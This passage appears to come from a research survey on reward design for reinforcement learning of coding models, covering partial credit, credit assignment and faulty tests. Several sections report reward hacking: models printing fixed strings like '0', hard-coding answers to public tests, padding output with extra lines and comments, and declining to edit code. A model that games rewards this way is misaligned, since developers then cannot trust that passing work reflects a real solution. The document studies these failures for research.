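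The size of the effect is harder to determine. Xu and colleagues resampled the issues to get a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.3 points for full CodeLift's lead over the all-pass reward on Verified. An interval of that width around the 1.2 points from test weighting alone would include zero. Even a somewhat wider interval around the 3.3 points on Pro would exclude zero.

These intervals don't include variation between training runs, because Xu and colleagues trained each method only once. After step 180, the all-pass run's score on Verified moved between 30.4% and 35.0% from one check to the next, while CodeLift's stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%. Some of that movement is noise in the checks themselves, but the all-pass run's 4.6-point range is larger than most of the gaps in the table. However, the team had decided before it began to compare the methods at step 200.

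The evaluation of VeRPO is also not quite fair. In the adaptation by Xu and colleagues, each run of the agent's own tests counts as another attempt and triggers VeRPO's 0.95 discount. An agent that tests its work four times before submitting a correct patch therefore earns 0.77, compared with 0.95 for an agent that never tests. VeRPO's weights might do better without this discount, and on Pro they already come within 0.7 points of full CodeLift.

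A second experiment used a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and 1,100 issues from another collection, SWE-rebench:

| Reward and method | Verified, pass@4 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.80 | 34.59 | 49.94 |
| All-pass, RLOO | 63.20 | 34.30 | 50.88 |
| All-pass, GRPO | 61.36 | 34.77 | 50.38 |
| CodeLift, RLOO | 65.40 | 35.95 | 51.76 |
| CodeLift, GRPO | 65.80 | 35.76 | 51.40 |

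CodeLift is ahead in every column, but on Pro the lead is only 0.9 to 1.7 points. All the training and test problems in both experiments are in Python, and so are the tools that detect when an agent runs its own tests.

### Why the plain pass rate collapsed

To explain the collapse, Xu and colleagues scored the patches from the CodeLift run under both rules. They sorted the patches by whether each had a net gain or a net loss in passing tests compared with the original code, counting a test function run on many inputs as one test. The average penalty for a net loss was 3.71 times the average reward for a net gain under the pass rate, and 1.08 times under CodeLift's weights.

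If each edit brings either an average gain or an average loss, a loss-to-gain ratio of 3.71 makes editing worthwhile only when it succeeds at least 79% of the time, since 3.71/(3.71 + 1) = 0.79. At a ratio of 1.08, the threshold falls to 52%. The model resolved 26% of the Verified issues before training, so leaving the code alone was often the better choice.

The gains were also small. Of the patches that made exactly one more test function pass completely and had a higher pass rate as a result, 66% gained less than 0.05.

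The collapsing run shows the expected pattern. Around step 50, 58.3% of positive advantage under the pass rate went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Under CodeLift, 81.6% went to patches that improved it. A patch that leaves the pass rate unchanged gets a positive advantage whenever the other patches in its group lower it on average, and the update then makes such patches more likely.

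The harmonic mean differs from the pass rate only in how it balances the two kinds of tests; both treat tests of the same kind equally. The run that used the harmonic mean didn't collapse, so the imbalance is probably the main cause of the collapse. But fixing the imbalance only removed the harm, since the run did no better than the all-pass reward.

Fixed difficulty weights, which ranged from 1 to 3, did not prevent the collapse, probably because they were too weak. With *SWE-bench*'s average test counts, tripling the weight of every fail-to-pass test would raise those tests' share of the reward from 8% to 20%, which still leaves 80% for code that already works.

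In repair, an all-pass reward can also fail when attempts end before the agent submits a patch. In *SWE-Master* (2026), about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens before submission, often because the agent kept rechecking its work. These attempts got zero reward regardless of their progress, and training eventually collapsed. *SWE-Master* fixed this by automatically submitting the unfinished patch and adjusting its reward according to why the attempt had stopped.

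### Other ways to score a partial repair

*SWE-Master* describes the all-pass reward over both kinds of test as standard. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) also uses it, with added penalties for long responses and tool errors. Several other teams gave repair agents partial credit in 2026, and they all separated the two kinds of test.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) rewards a patch for the share of fail-to-pass tests it passes, but gives zero if it breaks any pass-to-pass test. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted sum of the pass rates on the two kinds of test, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then scales it up and adds small bonuses for good working habits.

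*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a patch by the share of fail-to-pass tests it passes. If the patch breaks any pass-to-pass tests, the score drops by 0.1 plus half the share broken. Issues often have ten or even a hundred times as many pass-to-pass tests as fail-to-pass tests, so without the fixed 0.1, breaking one would barely lower the score. The score adjusts the credit for individual steps, on top of an all-pass reward for the final patch.

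Applied to the four invented patches, with the score for a full pass set to 1, the rules give:

| Patch | Pass rate | Harmonic mean | CodeLift | Mehta and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, tests only | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, changes nothing | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| H, half fixed, two broken | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Q, half fixed | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
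| X, all fixed, one broken | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Only the plain pass rate ranks N above H. The rules differ most on X. Mehta and colleagues give it no reward, so that the model is never rewarded for breaking old behavior to add new behavior, while the other rules rank it highest or tied for highest. X might be one line away from perfect, or it might have broken something that matters more to a user than the original issue, and the test results don't show which.

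The rules also behave differently on issues that are too hard for the model. If no patch in a group passes a fail-to-pass test, the harmonic mean and the rule used by Mehta and colleagues give every patch zero, so the group provides no training signal. The other rules still score the patches by what they broke, so a patch that changes nothing gets the top score. This teaches the model not to break working code, but on a training set full of such issues it would bring back some of the incentive to change nothing.

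*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Kuaishou, describes a reward that gives a full score only for passing every test and partial credit for failed attempts that make progress without breaking anything. The model solved 65.2% of SWE-bench Pro, second among the five models compared, but the report doesn't isolate the effect of the partial credit.

Some repairs consist of several changes that build on one another. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines related past changes to a project into one large task and records which change depends on which. A change can earn no more credit than the least complete change it depends on. If a patch passes 40% of the tests for a new data format and all the tests for an export function that needs it, the export function also gets 40% credit. The full reward adds the unadjusted share of fail-to-pass tests passed and a bonus for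 solving the whole task, and subtracts a penalty for broken tests. *WEAVE* reports that this reward outperformed both an all-pass reward and partial credit that ignores the dependencies.

Mehta and colleagues report the largest-scale use of partial credit in repair. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 requests for new features. The gains show that this kind of partial credit works at that scale, but the study didn't test whether it works better than the all-pass reward, because no copy of the model was trained with that reward.

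Their analysis of failures does suggest why partial credit could help a strong model. When the untrained model failed on DeepSWE, the median attempt still passed 86% of the fail-to-pass tests, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing. An all-pass reward gives these near misses the same score as attempts that achieved nothing.

But the share of tests passed doesn't measure how much of the work is done. In one task with 20 requirements, the model passed 121 of 137 fail-to-pass tests, and all 16 failures came from one mistake, defining two functions in the wrong place. Another mistake might have caused only one failure. The rule used by Mehta and colleagues would penalize the first mistake 16 times as much as the second. CodeLift would merge the 16 tests into one group if every patch in the sample either passed all of them or failed all of them.

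## Can a failed test be traced to the lines or steps that caused it?

A crash usually comes with a line number, but a wrong answer doesn't show which line caused it. Researchers have tried to find the faulty code using execution traces, learned judges and tests of unfinished solutions. Most of the reported gains in correctness are a few percentage points or less, and the methods that locate errors more precisely need a correct solution for comparison.

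### One number for every token

The usual update combines a program's test results into one advantage, no matter how many the trainer keeps. This advantage applies equally to every token because the log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

This does no harm on average, because lines that don't affect the result turn up in both good and bad programs, so their updates cancel over many samples. But it does add noise. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains a model to divide credit among the lines of a repair, calculates that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the length of the text. If only 20 tokens of a 100-token patch are real edits, a perfect division of credit would cut the variance to a fifth. An imperfect division can be worse than noise, because if it keeps penalizing the wrong line, more samples don't cancel the error.

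### Error messages and code that never ran

In *RLTF*, Liu and colleagues added a penalty of −0.3 for errors and used the type of error to decide where it should fall:

| Error | Code penalized |
|---|---|
| Bad index, wrong type, undefined name, division by zero | The line in the error message |
| Syntax error | The line in the error message, or the whole program if it hit the length limit |
| Timeout, runaway recursion | The whole program |
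| Bad indentation, unclosed triple quotes | None |

Each token's penalty was multiplied by the program's length divided by the faulty line's length, so that a short line counts as much in total as a whole program. In a 200-token program, each token of a faulty 10-token line gets −0.3 × 20 = −6.

Adding the line penalty to whole-program rewards had a small effect. On the 5,000 test problems of APPS, it raised the pass@1 of a model with 770 million parameters from 1.37% to 1.41%, a difference of about two problems. Pass@1000 rose more, from 18.3% to 19.3%.

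A program can crash on a different line from the one with the mistake. Program C from the largest-product problem deletes repeats and multiplies the two largest numbers that remain. Given the list 5, 5, it would be left with one number and crash on the line that looks up the second. *RLTF* would penalize that line, although the mistake is in the line that deleted the repeat.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, excluded code that the tests never ran, since it can't have affected the result. In one of their examples, a test input runs only 75% of the reference solution. They combined this with a curriculum in which the model first completes the end of a reference solution and gradually takes over more of it. Pass@1 on their own collection of problems was:

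| Training | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.7% |
| Excluding unexecuted code | 34.6% |
| Curriculum | 35.5% |
| Both | 36.1% |

Excluding unexecuted code added 2.9 points by itself but only 0.6 on top of the curriculum. The problems had an average of three tests each. Larger test suites run more of a program's branches, which leaves less code to exclude.

### Why a wrong answer rarely points to a line

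Given the list −9, −8, 2, 3, program C returns 6 instead of 72. Every line runs as intended, but C never multiplies the two smallest numbers, and missing code has no tokens to penalize. Program B's double loop is correct but too slow, so the fault is in the algorithm. Even when a line is wrong, a programmer can often repair the program in several places, and the test result doesn't show which to choose.

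Keeping test results separate could help locate the faulty lines. If a line runs on the failing tests but not on the passing ones, it is reasonable to suspect that line. This works only when different tests take different paths through the program. If the program has no branches, every line runs on every test, so comparing the tests doesn't narrow down which line is at fault.

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses successes to assign credit when training on interactive web pages, because a failure can be caused by missing code. The trainer records which functions run when an action on the page succeeds, such as a click that does what it should, and shifts the page's credit toward those functions. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses failures. For each requirement that a program doesn't meet, its method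 marks the code that seems responsible, then adds related code such as the enclosing function and anything that reads or writes the same data. Marking this extra code makes it more likely that the fault is included, but also includes more correct code.

### Predicting where a program goes wrong

A line can also be defined as wrong if the model can't write a correct program after it. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained a second network to recognize such lines. To label a failed program, they cut it off after some line and had the model finish it 20 times. If any attempt passed every test, they labeled the lines up to the cut as good. They used binary search to find the first line after which every attempt failed. In their five-line example, the model could still succeed after line 3 but not after line 4, so they labeled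 lines 4 and 5 as bad.

These labels depend on the model's ability as well as on the code. If the model succeeds 5% of the time from a good start, all 20 attempts will fail 36% of the time, and the good start will get a bad label. Labeling also takes a lot of computation, because a 30-line program can need five cuts and up to 100 extra completions.

Dai and colleagues used the network in two ways. It gave an extra reward at the end of each line, and it served as the starting point for PPO's value network, which predicts the reward. The scores on LiveCodeBench were:

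| Use of the line-scoring network | Doubao-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, all-pass reward only | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| Starting point for the value network | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Line rewards | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Both | 29.8% | 30.1% |

The line rewards alone gained 0.7 and 1.0 points. With 612 problems and ten programs each, the rule of thumb used earlier gives a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 points, so chance could explain either gain. Using the network both ways gained 1.6 and 2.6 points.

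The choice of labeled examples mattered at least as much. Doubao-Lite scored 29.8% when the line-scoring network learned only from failed programs that the model could still complete correctly from some line. When the network learned from all the examples, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9%, less than it scored without the network. The model could also collect rewards by writing extra lines and comments, so Dai and colleagues divided each line's reward by the number of lines and labeled comments as neutral.

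### Comparing a failed program with a correct one

A more recent method looks for the first moment at which a failed program departs from a correct one. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, proceed as follows:

1. Run the failed program and a reference solution on the first test that the program fails, and record the values of their variables at matching points.
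2. Have a second language model, the debugger, find the earliest point where the two runs differ.
3. Give the tokens at that point the program's whole advantage, divided equally among them, and give all other tokens zero.

Suppose the reference solution is program A, which sorts the list first, and program C also sorts its list. On the input 3, 7, 7, A's sorted list is 3, 7, 7 and C's is 3, 7, so the method finds the line in C that deletes repeats. On the input −9, −8, 2, 3, the sorted lists match. The runs differ only when A multiplies the two smallest numbers, and C has no line that does this.

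The comparison makes sense only if the two programs have a similar structure. If they don't, the method spreads the advantage evenly over the whole program. If a program crashes, the method uses the line in the error message. About 35% of the sampled programs went through the full comparison.

The formula can make a bug more likely when it is combined with partial credit. Kumar and colleagues use the pass rate as the reward, so a failed program can have a positive advantage, and the formula places all of it on the faulty code. Program B's pass rate, for example, gave it an advantage of +0.25 before any scaling. The all-pass reward avoids this problem because a failed program can never score above the group's average. *RLTF* avoids it too, because its line penalty is always negative.

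The results were still positive on two sets of short Python problems:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| *RLTF* | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| *StepCoder*, excluding unexecuted code | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| Trace comparison, debugger with 1.5 billion parameters | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Trace comparison, debugger with 7 billion parameters | 82.1% | 68.9% |
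| Trace comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as debugger | 83.7% | 67.8% |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3.1-point lead over GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter debugger is about five problems. For single attempts, the standard error of that gap is also about 3 points. The *StepCoder* scores are identical to those in the original paper, where the model was also trained with the curriculum, so they may not come from a new run.

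The trained model's prompt also included a list of requirements, such as which data structures to use, that a language model drew up from the reference solution. The GRPO run had no such list, so part of the gain could come from the list. According to the paper, placing the advantage on random code removed most of the gain, which suggests that the location matters too.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the model isn't simply learning from the debugger, because after training it beat the smallest debugger by 8.2 points on HumanEval. But it already beat that debugger by 7.9 points before training. The method did slightly worse than plain GRPO on both sets when it used the smallest debugger, so it seems to need a capable debugger.

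### Credit for the steps of a repair

An agent that repairs a repository leaves a complete version of the project after each edit. A trainer can therefore test its unfinished work, which is rarely possible with half a function. VeRPO already gives each of several attempts its own partial credit. In CodeLift, Xu and colleagues divide credit within a single attempt:

1. Each time the agent runs its own tests, save a copy of the code.
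2. Run the hidden tests on each copy, and keep the copies where the results have changed.
3. Score these copies with the same test weights as the final patches.
4. Divide the attempt into stretches that end at a kept copy or the final patch, and give all the actions in a stretch the same advantage.

With RLOO, the formula is

advantage of a stretch = score at its end − mean final score of the other attempts

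The results of the agent's own tests don't affect the reward. They only determine when the trainer saves a copy.

In the earlier example with five patches, patch 5 has a final score of 0.7 and the other four average 0.25. The agent ran its own tests twice along the way:

| End of the stretch | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second copy | 0.8 | +0.55 |
| Final patch | 0.7 | +0.45 |

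The last stretch lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.7 but still gets +0.45, because the formula compares the code with other attempts' final patches, not with its own state one stretch earlier. The formula rewards actions that leave the code in a good state, even if they made it slightly worse.

CodeLift works better in a case from the numerical library NumPy. The agent fixed a version-number parser so that it passed all eight tests, then rewrote it and broke five of them. If judged only by the final patch, the repair and the rewrite would both get −0.52. CodeLift gives the repair +0.14 and the rewrite −0.52.

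In a case from the web library aiohttp, the agent added a necessary check but forgot an import, then added the import and passed every test. CodeLift scores the first stretch of actions at −0.86, and that penalty also applies to the check, which stayed in the final patch. A stretch can contain many actions, and one mistake lowers the credit for all of them.

Adding this step credit to CodeLift's test weighting raised pass@1 by 2.47 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.28 on SWE-bench Pro. When Xu and colleagues added it to the harmonic-mean reward instead, pass@1 rose more on Pro (2.44 points) than on Verified (1.10 points). Each method was trained only once, so it is hard to say where step credit helps most.

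This requires an average of 2.35 extra patch evaluations per attempt, or about 1,200 per training step of 512 attempts. The evaluations run on ordinary processors and don't require the model to generate more text.

Few of these evaluations changed the credit. Over 210 training batches, Xu and colleagues recorded 1,047 stretches that ended before the final patch. If the record covers every attempt, that is about one stretch per hundred attempts and one for every 240 extra evaluations. Such a rare signal seems unlikely to explain a 2.47-point gain, so some of the gain may be random variation between training runs. The credit may also have had its effect by making these stretches rarer, since a run without it had 5,741.

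A language model can also judge the steps directly. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to fix code that didn't compile, with no tests available. The judge scored each step from 0 to 1, giving low scores to steps that added little, such as reopening a file. High-scoring steps got more of the positive advantage when an attempt succeeded, and low-scoring steps got more of the penalty when it failed.

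Accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average attempt shortened from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The judge compared the agent's work with a known repair, so this method also needs a correct solution.

### Which edit repaired which bug?

When a program has several bugs, repairing one of them may not be enough to pass the tests. In PreciseCoder, Zhan and colleagues therefore check each repair separately. They start from a fully corrected program, replace the reference repair of one bug with the model's edit, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the model has fixed that bug, even if its other edits failed.

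PreciseCoder combines the all-pass reward with a second reward, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of bugs that the model fixed, and *precision* is the share of its edited lines that were needed. If a program passes every test, PreciseCoder sets recall to 1. Suppose a program has two bugs, and the model fixes one by changing one line but changes three more lines without fixing the other. The all-pass reward is 0, but recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/4, so the second reward is 0.33.

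| Model size | Training | Tasks passed | Precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| 4 billion | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |
| 9 billion | Tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 |
| 9 billion | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 |
| 27 billion | Tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 |
| 27 billion | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 |

Like the 4-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the larger PreciseCoder models made smaller edits. The PreciseCoder models also left correct code alone more often. When Zhan and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model to debug programs with no bugs, it left 48.0% of them unchanged, compared with 19.3% for the version trained on tests alone.

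A version that rewarded recall but not precision passed 57.2% of the tasks, 2.1 points more than training on tests alone. The standard error for single attempts is about 1.4 points, so this is weak evidence that crediting each repaired bug helps a model pass more tests.

PreciseCoder uses the location of the edits only to calculate the reward. All the model's tokens still get the same advantage, so an unnecessary edit lowers the credit for the necessary ones too. The method also needs a reference repair for every bug, which is easy to supply when the trainer has planted the bugs. Although it trained only on single-line bugs, the 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.1% when trained on tests alone.

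### When the model writes the tests

Credit is much easier to divide when the model writes a set of tests. Unlike a program, which usually breaks if one line is removed, the set still works without any one of its tests. The trainer can therefore run each test separately and assign its result to the tokens in that test.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, trained models to write short test suites for Python functions. They ran each suite on many copies of the function, each with a small deliberate error, and credited a test for every faulty copy that it was the first to catch. The advantage of each token in test k is then

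advantage of the suite + 0.5 × (share first caught by test k − average share over the suite's tests)

In the paper's example, three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 faulty copies. The average share is 0.14, and each test's adjustment is half the difference between its share and that average, which gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. The model learns to write more tests like the first, even if the suite as a whole did badly.

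With this credit, a 4-billion-parameter model's suites caught 49.9% of the faulty copies with an average of 2.6 tests. Without it, they caught 41.2% with 3.1 tests. The evaluation covered 2,126 functions, so the choice of functions is unlikely to explain the 8.7-point gap. But the share of tests that were correct, meaning they passed on the original function, was 68.8% with the credit and 77.1% without it.

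Even here, matching credit to text was difficult. The trainer had to convert the suite back into tokens to find where each test began and ended, and in about a third of the suites the new tokens didn't match the ones the model had written. Every token in those suites got the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO.

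## Which reward is easier to exploit, and which copes with faulty tests?

The pass rate is easier to exploit, because a wrong program can earn most of it. The all-pass reward is more sensitive to faulty tests, because one wrong expected answer is enough to reject a correct program. In a study that varied both the reward and the tests, improving the tests made a bigger difference than giving partial credit.

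### Credit for a constant answer

Some problems have only two possible answers. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether a number is non-prime, with two tests. The correct answer is False for 2 and True for 10. A program that always prints "True" passes one of the two tests, so its pass-rate reward is 0.5 and its all-pass reward is 0.

Whether training makes such programs more common depends on how well the model's other programs score. Suppose 20% of its genuine attempts pass every test and the rest crash. Genuine attempts then have an average pass rate of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for printing a constant. Printing a constant gets the higher reward until genuine attempts average more than 0.5, so the risk is greatest on problems that are hard for the model.

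A trainer can reduce the risk by putting several cases into one test, as many Codeforces problems do. Each test then works like an all-pass reward, because a program must get every case right to pass it. If a test contains ten yes-or-no cases, and a program that always prints the same answer has a 50% chance of being right on each, that program passes the whole test about once in a thousand times.

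When Li and colleagues trained models on the pass rate, constant answers don't seem to have become dominant. The models' pass@1 on contest problems stayed close to that of models rewarded only for passing every test.

### A reward for running without errors

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did see models exploit partial credit. They trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a language with far less public code than Python, using the all-pass reward. In two further runs, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that printed a wrong answer but finished without an error. The share of programs that passed every test was:

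| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| All-pass plus 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| All-pass plus 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The models trained with the extra reward often announced a "draft" answer, then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

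The gap on the Codeforces problems is more convincing. It is 9 to 11 points on 105 problems, more than four times the standard error by the rule of thumb used earlier. On LiveCodeBench, two other runs with the ordinary reward scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so the second run's 20.2% is within the normal range.

The fixed string could earn more reward on average than a genuine attempt when the model was unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose half of the model's failed programs run without an error. A genuine attempt that succeeds with probability p then earns p + 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − p) on average, while a fixed string always earns 0.2. The fixed string earns more whenever p is below 11%. Before training, the model solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, and its chance on many individual problems must have been lower.

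Keeping the extra reward small does little to prevent exploitation under GRPO, as in Wang's ALFWorld runs. If 31 programs in a group of 32 crash and one runs, the one that runs gets an advantage of +5.57. Under the all-pass reward, a program would get the same advantage for being the only one in the group to pass every test.

This was credit for running, so a program that prints "0" earned 0.2 on every problem. A pass rate would reward that program only for tests whose answer is 0. The staged reward that Sijwali and Saha gave their small model has the same weakness.

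Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which is closer to a pass rate. Models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests. A pass rate also rewards hard-coding if the suite includes the examples printed in the question. Hard-coding two examples gives a reward of 0.05 in a suite of 40 tests, but 0.40 in a suite of five. Leaving the printed examples out of the suite would remove this incentive.

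### Why DeepCoder refused partial credit

DeepCoder's developers had similar concerns. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the intended task. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the all-pass reward was meant to keep the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. Neither article mentions an experiment that compared the rewards.

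The Lua runs support the first concern. However, DeepCoder's choice of tests gave some protection against memorized answers. It kept the 15 tests with the longest inputs, and the examples printed in a question tend to be short. On a problem with many tests, a program that only stored the answers to the printed examples would probably have passed none of the selected tests.

The second concern applies even when the model isn't exploiting anything. Partial credit can favor a program that handles only simple cases, and such a program may be a genuine attempt, like the slow program in Li and colleagues' study that passed 84% of its tests.

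### Wrong programs that pass every test

A model can also exploit the all-pass reward if the tests are weak. When a problem has only one test, the all-pass reward is identical to the pass rate. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues found that about 3,300 of the 12,300 or so problems in a checked version of TACO had a single test, and 40% of all the problems had five or fewer.

Wrong programs earn the all-pass reward less often than they earn partial credit, but when one does, the update toward it can be stronger than under the pass-rate reward. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are wrong, but one passes all five tests, eight pass four, and seven pass three. GRPO gives the first program an advantage of +3.87 under the all-pass reward and +2.29 under the pass rate.

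Ye and colleagues examined how much test quality matters. Their method, Themis, has a language model write two programs for each problem, one to check that inputs follow the problem's rules and one to generate ordinary, extreme and difficult inputs. A known-correct solution supplies the expected answers. Themis then selects a small set of tests, about 20 per problem, that still catches most of a collection of wrong programs.

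TACO's original tests missed 10.7% of the wrong programs, and the reduced Themis suites missed 5.3%. This comparison somewhat favors Themis, because Themis used the same kind of wrong program to select its tests.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on different problems and tests. The setup largely followed DeepCoder's, so the reward was probably all-pass. The last column averages LiveCodeBench with stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP:

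| Training data | LiveCodeBench | Average of three test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.9% | 57.2% |
| KodCode, 10,000 random problems | 16.4% | 56.7% |
| KodCode, 10,000 filtered problems | 17.5% | 57.7% |
| KodCode, filtered, with Themis tests | 19.4% | 58.8% |
| TACO, original tests | 18.7% | 57.9% |
| TACO, Themis tests | 20.1% | 59.4% |

In training on random problems from KodCode, a collection of machine-written problems and tests, the average reward rose quickly toward 1, so most groups gave almost no update. The average score ended slightly below its starting point. Ye and colleagues blame weak tests that accepted wrong programs. But easy problems would have the same effect, and Luo and colleagues, who trained DeepCoder, found KodCode too easy for their model. The filtering removed both easy problems and problems with too few tests, so it doesn't separate the two causes.

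The comparisons that mainly change the tests are more informative. Using Themis tests raised LiveCodeBench scores by 1.9 points when training on KodCode and 1.4 when training on TACO. Three other models trained on TACO gained 0.6 to 1.2 points. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, since the standard error for single attempts would be about 1.3 points even on a full set of 880 problems. All five comparisons showed a gain, though they aren't independent.

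### One faulty test among forty

The opposite error is a test that rejects correct programs. Suppose 10% of all tests have a wrong expected answer, independently of one another, and a problem has 40 tests. The chance that a correct program passes all of them is

0.9^40 = 0.015

The all-pass reward would therefore reject the correct program 98.5% of the time. The program's pass rate would fall only from 1 to 0.9 on average.

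The largest-product problem shows what happens within a group. Add a sixth test with the list −9, −8, 2, 3, whose author forgot about negative numbers and gave 6 as the expected answer. The correct answer is 72. Program C, which multiplies the two largest numbers, is the only one to pass this test:

| Program | Pass rate | GRPO, pass rate | GRPO, all-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.83 | +1.07 | 0 |
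| B, correct but slow | 0.67 | +0.53 | 0 |
| C, wrong method | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D, does not run | 0.00 | −1.60 | 0 |

The pass rate still ranks the correct program first despite the faulty test. Under the all-pass reward, the model learns nothing from this problem, however often it writes a correct program, because that test rejects it every time. But the update doesn't push the model away from the correct program.

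A faulty test can do more direct harm if it rejects only some correct programs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, includes an example problem in which the program is given a tree (a network without loops) and each node's total distance to all the others. The program must work out the whole-number length of each connection.

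In one generated test, eight nodes form a line, and the first two have totals of 32 and 28. Moving from the first node to the second brings seven nodes closer and takes one farther away, so the total should fall by six times the length of the connection. That length would have to be 4/6, but it must be a whole number, so the input is invalid. The expected answer is 0, apparently because the known-correct solution rounds down. A program that rounds to the nearest whole number would print 1 and fail, although both programs are correct on every valid input. If all the other tests are sound, the all-pass reward would train the model to prefer rounding down for no good reason.

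### Why faulty tests must cluster

The Ant Group team's method, RobustTests, used a language model to write programs with subtle mistakes and then tests to expose them. A checker rejected about 30% of the roughly 200 generated tests per problem as invalid. The team inspected the remaining tests by hand and found that about 10% were also invalid.

Despite those faults, many problems must have test suites that correct programs can pass. The model trained on these tests with the all-pass reward scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% for one trained on the original *CodeContests+* tests. If the faults were independent, only about 49 of the 3,300 training problems would have 40 sound tests, and the model would have had almost nothing to learn from. Some invalid tests may be harmless because correct programs happen to agree on the answer, but the rest must be concentrated in a limited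 number of problems.

This is to be expected, because all the tests for a problem share one checker and one reference solution. If the checker lacks a rule, many test inputs can break that rule, and if the solution has a bug, every expected answer affected by the bug will be wrong.

The paper also reports that the model's success rate on some problems "reaches 1" as the tests become more varied, and attributes this to tests that reject correct programs. Such tests would explain a success rate of 0, so the 1 is probably a misprint. If so, this result is further evidence that the damage is concentrated in particular problems.

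Clustering greatly reduces the advantage of the pass rate. In each row of this table, 10% of all tests are faulty, every problem has 40 tests, and a faulty test rejects every correct program:

| Where the faulty tests are | Average all-pass reward of a correct program | Average pass rate of a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Spread independently over all problems | 0.015 | 0.90 |
| In a quarter of the problems, 40% of the tests in each | 0.75 | 0.90 |
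| In a tenth of the problems, every test | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When most of a suite is faulty, the pass rate can be the more harmful reward. If four tests with the same mistake about negative numbers were added to the original five, program C would have a pass rate of 0.67 and the correct program A only 0.56. Training on the pass rate would then favor the wrong method, while the all-pass reward would give no training signal for the group.

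This happens with real tests. In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tests written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 500 per problem. They call a test misleading if wrong programs are more likely to pass it than correct ones. Among tests that some programs pass and others fail, 18.8% for HumanEval and 26.3% for MBPP were misleading.

On 52 of MBPP's 427 problems, wrong programs passed at least as many tests on average as correct ones. If the misleading tests had been spread evenly across problems, the good tests would have outweighed them on practically every problem. Misleading tests are probably less common in most training sets, where a known-correct solution supplies the expected answers.

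### Finding a faulty test from the other results

*ACES* uses the separate test results to find misleading tests without knowing which programs are correct:

1. Set one test aside and rank the programs by how many of the others they pass.
2. Take every pair in which one program passes the set-aside test and the other fails it, and calculate how often the passing program ranks higher, counting a tie as half.
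3. If the share is one half or less, give the test no weight. If it is higher, give the test more weight the further the share is above one half, adjusted for how many programs pass.

In the group above, only program C passes the faulty test. On the other five tests, C ranks above D but below A and B, so the share is 1/3 and the faulty test gets no weight. A trainer who dropped that test could go back to the all-pass reward, and program A would again count as a full pass. The trainer could not identify the faulty test from the pass rates alone, because they don't show which programs passed which test.

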